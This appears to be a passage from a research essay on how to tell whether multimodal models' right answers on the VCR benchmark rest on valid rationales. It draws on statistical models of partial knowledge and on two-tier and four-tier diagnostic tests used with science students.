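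The planted-sentence experiments offer more direct evidence for the objection. They suggest that a model can attend to the right part of the image and still take its answer from somewhere else. On scene questions, MiMo-VL-7B concentrated its attention on the object in question about as strongly when it adopted the false claim (3.9 times the density elsewhere in the image) as when it recovered (3.8 times). InternVL3.5-8B's attention was less concentrated when it adopted the claim (1.5 times) than when it recovered (3.1 times), so attention is still relevant. But that model had the second-highest average precision in VIGOR, at 30.6%, and it recovered from only 46.0% of the false claims about scenes.

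Combining the two designs would give stronger evidence. Researchers could cover the region a model attends to, then separately cover a region of the same size elsewhere, and check whether the answer changes in each case.

### What plausibility checks can miss on visual commonsense

None of these four studies gives a rate for VCR, but they show that a right answer with a plausible rationale may still be unsupported, so counts based on plausibility can miss cases. In the persuasive-image test by Lee and colleagues, the trained models gave a right answer with a valid rationale on 58.9% of questions and a right answer with an invalid rationale on 15.4%. Nobody has measured how many answers in the first group the models reached in some way that their rationales didn't report. If it were a tenth, right answers with faulty rationales would make up 21.3% of questions.

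Counts based on traces can also err in the other direction, by including mistakes that did not affect the answer. In the planted-sentence test, many models left a false statement in the trace but answered from the true fact. A strict judge would fail such a trace.

Measuring the real share on VCR would be harder than on questions about the color of a cap, because judgments about motives usually rest on several details. If researchers edited the vault out of the robbery picture, the gun and the barred windows would still suggest a bank robbery. A model that had relied on the vault could reasonably give the same answer, so a fair test would have to remove the details both one at a time and together.

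## What mixed outcomes say about partial knowledge

When GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision picked the right rationale after a wrong answer, Wang and Zhao concluded that the models had some of the knowledge a question requires but lacked other crucial parts. That may be true, but guesses, shortcuts and flawed options can also produce mixed outcomes. One test is to calculate how often these outcomes would occur if models never had partial knowledge.

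### Two predictions from the same scores

Suppose that one piece of knowledge settles both choices. For the robbery picture, it might be that the men are robbing a bank. A model that has this knowledge gets the answer and the rationale right, and a model that lacks it guesses each time among four options. If it has the knowledge for a share *k* of the questions, its accuracy on each choice is

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

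GPT-4V scored 80% on answers and 72% on rationales, an average of 76%. Suppose it knows both the answer and the rationale on a share *k* of questions, and guesses each from four options on the rest. An accuracy of 76% on each choice then gives a *k* of 68%. On the other 32% of questions, the chance of a right answer with a wrong rationale is 1/4 × 3/4, so this outcome should make up only 6% of all questions. A wrong answer with a right rationale should also make up 6%.

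The independent model instead treats the two choices as unrelated. GPT-4V should then give a right answer with a wrong rationale on 22.4% of questions (0.80 × 0.28) and a wrong answer with a right rationale on 14.4% (0.20 × 0.72). The table compares both predictions with the results.

| Outcome | GPT-4V, all-or-nothing | GPT-4V, independent | GPT-4V, actual | Gemini, all-or-nothing | Gemini, independent | Gemini, actual |
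|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70% | 57.6% | 56% | 65% | 51.8% | 48% |
| Right answer, wrong rationale | 6% | 22.4% | 24% | 7% | 22.2% | 26% |
| Wrong answer, right rationale | 6% | 14.4% | 16% | 7% | 18.2% | 22% |
| Both wrong | 18% | 5.6% | 4% | 21% | 7.8% | 4% |

The all-or-nothing model fits the results poorly. It predicts 6 mixed outcomes for GPT-4V in 50 questions, but there were 20, and under the model the probability of 20 or more is about one in two million. For any value of *k*, it also predicts that "both wrong" will be three times as common as each mixed outcome, because a guess among four options is three times as likely to be wrong as right. But "both wrong" was the rarest outcome for GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and all the leaderboard entries examined earlier.

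Better guessing only partly rescues it. If a model without the knowledge still gets each choice right with probability *g*, each mixed outcome has a share of

(1 − accuracy) × g

A model with 76% accuracy that can always rule out two wrong options (*g* = 1/2) would produce each mixed outcome on 12% of questions. As *g* rises towards 76%, *k* falls to zero and the predictions become those of the independent model.

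We can estimate *k* for each entry by fitting this in-between version to the leaderboard scores, assuming the two stages are equally hard. Knowledge that settles both choices would cover about 1.5% of questions for R2C and 11% for GPT-4 with four examples. For OV-Grounding it would cover roughly a fifth, although its Q→AR is only 0.2 points above the prediction from independence. The two predictions barely differ when a model is this accurate, so a close match to independence is weak evidence against shared knowledge.

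The failure of the all-or-nothing model therefore supports partial knowledge only in a weak sense. What lets a model get one choice right is often not enough for the other, but the missing part need not be knowledge of the scene. Two independent coin flips, with 80% and 72% chances of heads, would fit GPT-4V's results just as well.

### Why difficulty should link the two choices

Differences in question difficulty alone should make right answers and right rationales occur together more often. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 95% of the time on the easy half of a test and 57% on the hard half, and chooses the right rationale at the same rates. It averages 76% on each. Even if the two choices are independent within each half, the model gets both right on 61.4% of all questions, compared with 57.8% if every question were equally hard. Each mixed outcome, a right answer with a wrong rationale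 or the reverse, falls from 18.2% to 14.6%.

In general,

Q→AR = Q→A × QA→R + covariance

The covariance measures how much the chances of success on the two choices rise and fall together from question to question. For R2C it is only about 0.2 percentage points. If difficulty affected both choices equally and nothing else linked them, R2C's chance of success would typically vary by about 4 points around its average. For GPT-4 with four examples, it would vary by about 9 points.

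Real questions probably vary more than that. In Wang and Zhao's sample, GPT-4V correctly answered every question about people's roles but only half of those about the scene, though each group had only a handful of questions. The small figures are therefore more likely to reflect the causes suggested earlier: difficulty specific to one set of options, and a supplied answer that hides the link.

### Other ways to get one part right

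Lucky guesses would explain few of GPT-4V's mixed outcomes, assuming that choosing an answer and choosing a rationale depend on separate knowledge and that the model guesses among four options whenever it lacks the knowledge for either choice. To score 80% on answers, it would have to know 73.3% of them and guess another 6.7% correctly. Since 28% of its rationales were wrong, lucky answers with wrong rationales would make up 1.9% of all questions, or about one of GPT-4V's 12 right answers with wrong rationales. Lucky rationales after wrong answers would also make up 1.9%, or about one of its 8 wrong answers with right rationales.

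The supplied answer can explain many more of the mixed outcomes, but only those where the model's own answer is wrong and its rationale is right. These are compatible with all-or-nothing knowledge because the supplied answer can lead a model to the right rationale. Right answers with wrong rationales are too common to fit that account. If knowing the answer always meant knowing the rationale, they could come only from the 6.7% of answers that GPT-4V guessed correctly, far short of the observed 24%.

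The two choices may also require different skills. Wang and Zhao's sample question asks what is wrong with a man in a picture, and one possible answer is that he is feeling depressed. The possible rationales are that someone is talking to him, probably to cheer him up; that he looks sad and is drinking; that he is walking with his head down; and that he is slumped on a bed with his eyes closed. Any of these could be a sign of depression, so the choice depends mainly on which one the picture shows. A model could judge the man's mood correctly from his face and still misread his posture.

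Results from Li and colleagues are consistent with choosing answers and choosing rationales being separate skills. In their 2023 study, training ViLBERT on general images and captions before training it on VCR raised its answer score from 69.3% to 72.4% and its rationale score from 71.0% to 74.5%. Its Q→AR score rose from 49.5% to 54.0%, very close to the 49.2% and 53.9% expected if the two choices were independent, so the extra training appears to have improved both without connecting them.

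A model can produce mixed outcomes by using shortcuts that require very little knowledge of the picture. *Learning to Correction* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that always picking the VCR option with the greatest overlap in people and objects is over 60% accurate. If such a rule were right 60% of the time at each stage, independently, it would give a right answer with a wrong rationale on 24% of questions, the same share as GPT-4V. But it would get both right on only 36%, so this rule alone can't explain GPT-4V's results.

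Some shortcuts involve only trivial partial knowledge. In one example from Chen and colleagues, two people are moving a boat into the ocean to escape. The wrong answers are that they are having a playdate, observing a test or racing go-karts. A model that recognizes only the boat could reject all three without knowing what the people intend.

Flawed options are a problem in tests for people too. *Student facility with ratio and proportion* (2015) criticizes a pair of questions in the Lawson Classroom Test of Scientific Reasoning, in which students choose an answer and then a reason. The wrong answer "about 7 1/2" is nearly as good as the correct "about 7 1/3", and two of the reasons seem correct. A student could therefore reason well and choose the right answer, but still have the reason marked wrong.

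VCR's human scores suggest a rough limit on this explanation. The majority vote of five people matched the official rationale on 93% of questions. If every miss came from a question with two equally good rationales, and the vote went to the unofficial one half the time, about 14% of questions would have two such rationales. A model that chose between them at random would then miss about 7% of rationales. That is a substantial part of GPT-4V's 24%, but less than half. The limit would be higher if people are better than models at guessing which good reason the question writer had in mind.

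### Tests that ask students for an answer and a reason

Science students can also get a right answer for a wrong reason. Two-tier tests check for this by asking a multiple-choice question about the content and then a second one about the reason for the answer. In *Diagnostic assessment in science as a means to improving teaching*, Treagust describes how to write them. The test writer first lists the statements that students should understand and maps how they relate. The writer then collects students' misconceptions from earlier research, interviews and written explanations, and uses them as the wrong options in the second question. Students get credit only if both choices are right.

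In one of Treagust's examples, students judge whether it is true that the compound of magnesium and oxygen can line furnace walls. The answer is "true", because strong ionic forces hold the compound together. One wrong reason is that the covalent bonds between the atoms are strong. A student who answers "true" and picks that reason knows the fact but probably misunderstands the bonding.

On a question with two answers and four reasons, a student who guesses both gets a right answer with a wrong reason 37.5% of the time, twice the rate for guessing on VCR. Test writers therefore look for patterns across many students. In one study that Treagust describes, 915 students took a 19-question chemistry test, and the results showed 18 misconceptions, each held by at least 10% of the students.

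In *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes and Halloun (1995) discuss both mixed outcomes for a physics test of 30 questions with five options each. A false positive is a Newtonian answer chosen for non-Newtonian reasons, and a false negative is a non-Newtonian answer from someone who understands Newtonian physics. From interviews, they estimate that people who understand the physics give false negatives less than 10% of the time, through carelessness or inattention. False positives are harder to prevent because random choices are right 20% of the time.

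They conclude that one right answer is much less informative than one wrong answer. They therefore recommend asking several questions about each concept in different situations, because a student with the wrong idea is unlikely to get all of them right by accident.

### How confidence separates guesses from misconceptions

A two-tier test can't distinguish a student who guessed from one who firmly believes something false. Hasan, Bagayoko and Kelley (1999) proposed combining students' answers with ratings of their certainty. A wrong answer suggests a gap in knowledge if the student's confidence is low and a misconception if it is high. Confidence in the answer is not enough, though, because students can be sure of a right answer for a wrong reason, as *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024) points out.

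Later tests therefore combine answers, reasons and confidence ratings. Three-tier tests have one confidence rating for the answer and reason together, while four-tier tests have a rating after each. The table gives the usual interpretation of four-tier results, taken from *A Review and Comparison of Diagnostic Instruments to Identify Students’ Misconceptions* (Kaltakci Gurel, Eryılmaz and McDermott, 2015), which covers 273 articles.

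| Answer | Reason | Sure of both | Unsure of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Scientific understanding | Lack of knowledge |
| Right | Wrong | False positive, or rarely a misconception | Lack of knowledge |
| Wrong | Right | False negative | Lack of knowledge |
| Wrong | Wrong | Misconception, or rarely a slip | Lack of knowledge |

The separate ratings matter because a student may be sure of the answer but unsure of the reason. With a single rating, this student could reasonably choose either "sure" or "not sure", and choosing "sure" would hide the doubt about the reason. However, the scheme also counts a student who understands the topic but lacks confidence as not knowing it.

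The probabilities a multimodal model assigns to the options could replace the ratings. R2C gave 60% to the rationale about a crib and 31% to the correct one about a photo, which looks more like a misreading than a guess. If it had given each of the four rationales about 25%, we could learn almost nothing from its choice about what it had seen.

### Where the comparison with students fails

The most important difference is that students justify their own answers, while VCR gives the model the correct answer to justify. Hestenes and Halloun could attribute false negatives to carelessness because they had interviewed people who understood the physics. The 8 cases in which GPT-4V chose a wrong answer and then the right rationale don't justify a similar conclusion.

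Treagust's wrong options come from mistakes that students make, so each one points to a particular misconception. VCR's, however, are sentences borrowed from other pictures, so a wrong choice may show only that the sentence happened to fit.

A model's confidence is also harder to interpret. The probabilities it assigns to the options can change with their wording, and its written claim to be 90% sure is itself generated text. Researchers would first have to check that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

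Newtonian physics is a connected theory, so success on one question should predict success on others. When critics found that answers to the Force Concept Inventory were only loosely related, Hestenes and Halloun replied that most of the students tested did not yet think in Newtonian terms and had fragmented ideas. They predicted that physics professors' answers would be almost perfectly related.

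That reasoning is harder to apply to VCR, where the weak link between answers and rationales would otherwise suggest that models' knowledge is fragmented too. VCR's questions concern thousands of unrelated scenes, and knowing why one person is pointing a gun doesn't help explain why another is smiling.

Even this interpretation of the physics results has a statistical weakness. Professors would make so few mistakes that their answers would vary little, which would make it hard to measure how the answers are related.

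### A better test of partial knowledge

A better test would have the model answer the question and then justify its own answer, right or wrong. Ayyubi and colleagues did part of this by passing the network's own answer to the rationale stage, and Lee and colleagues did so with written rationales about persuasive images.

The test would also include separate questions about the supporting facts, each in a new conversation so that earlier questions give no hints. For the robbery picture, the model might be asked whether there is a vault, whether the windows have bars and, without the picture, what kind of building usually has a vault. The answers would show whether the model missed a detail, lacked the general knowledge, or saw the detail and had the knowledge but failed to combine them. Selvaraju and colleagues asked models such sub-questions about general images, and Wang, You and colleagues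 did so for VCR.

The most useful guide may be a study of students. In *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda, Mae and colleagues (2018) gave 1,145 Japanese university students the physics test with ten added sub-questions. One original question asks which path a ball on a string takes when the string breaks. Its sub-questions ask separately about the force on the ball and its velocity just after the break. The researchers counted a right answer as a true positive only if the student also got every sub-question right.

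False positives on four of the 30 questions made up about 10% of a mid-level student's total score. The rule could exaggerate the problem, because every added sub-question is another chance to fail. But that doesn't explain all the results, since the question with four sub-questions had far fewer false positives among mid-level students than the three questions with two each. Earlier interviews had found faulty reasoning behind right answers to those three. To avoid giving hints, Yasuda and colleagues put most of the sub-questions after the main test and told students not to go back.

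Reordering the options would help identify guesses. A model that guesses at random each time it sees a four-option question has only a 1 in 256 chance of being right four times in a row. Reordering would also reveal a model that always picks the first option. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-thought Reinforcement Learning* already shuffles options during training to reward answers that stay the same.

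A model that matches words would pass the reordering test, so the wrong options must change too. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write new wrong answers for VCR questions, then had people filter them. For the boat picture, these include playing tug-of-war with the boat and trying to pull it out of the water. Each is labeled with the misconception it represents, such as getting the direction of the boat's movement wrong. These options are closer to Treagust's, but they represent misconceptions GPT-4 proposed, not mistakes researchers had observed in models.

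Questions with several valid rationales need a format that lets a model select more than one. Brassil and Couch gave undergraduates the same science questions either as ordinary multiple choice or with a true-or-false judgement for each option. A similar version of VCR could have the model judge whether each rationale is true of the picture and, separately, whether it would support the model's answer. The model could then mark both the vault and the barred windows as reasons to think the room is a bank.

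The table shows how researchers might interpret the combined results for the robbery picture.

| Result | Supporting facts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable right answer, poor reason | Right | The model has the facts but explains its answer badly |
| Stable right answer, poor reason | Wrong | A shortcut or a general expectation produced the answer |
| Stable wrong answer | Right | The model has some of the knowledge but fails to combine it |
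| Stable wrong answer | Wrong | The model misread the picture or lacks the general knowledge |
| Answer changes with the order or the wrong options | Right or wrong | The model is guessing or depends on how the options appear |

The third row would be the clearest evidence for Wang and Zhao's interpretation, but it would not prove that the model used those facts when it answered. Proving that requires changing the evidence in the picture.

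The test would also need far more than 50 questions. At GPT-4's leaderboard accuracy, for example, it would take roughly 2,200 questions to distinguish a link of 0.8 percentage points between answers and rationales from independence.
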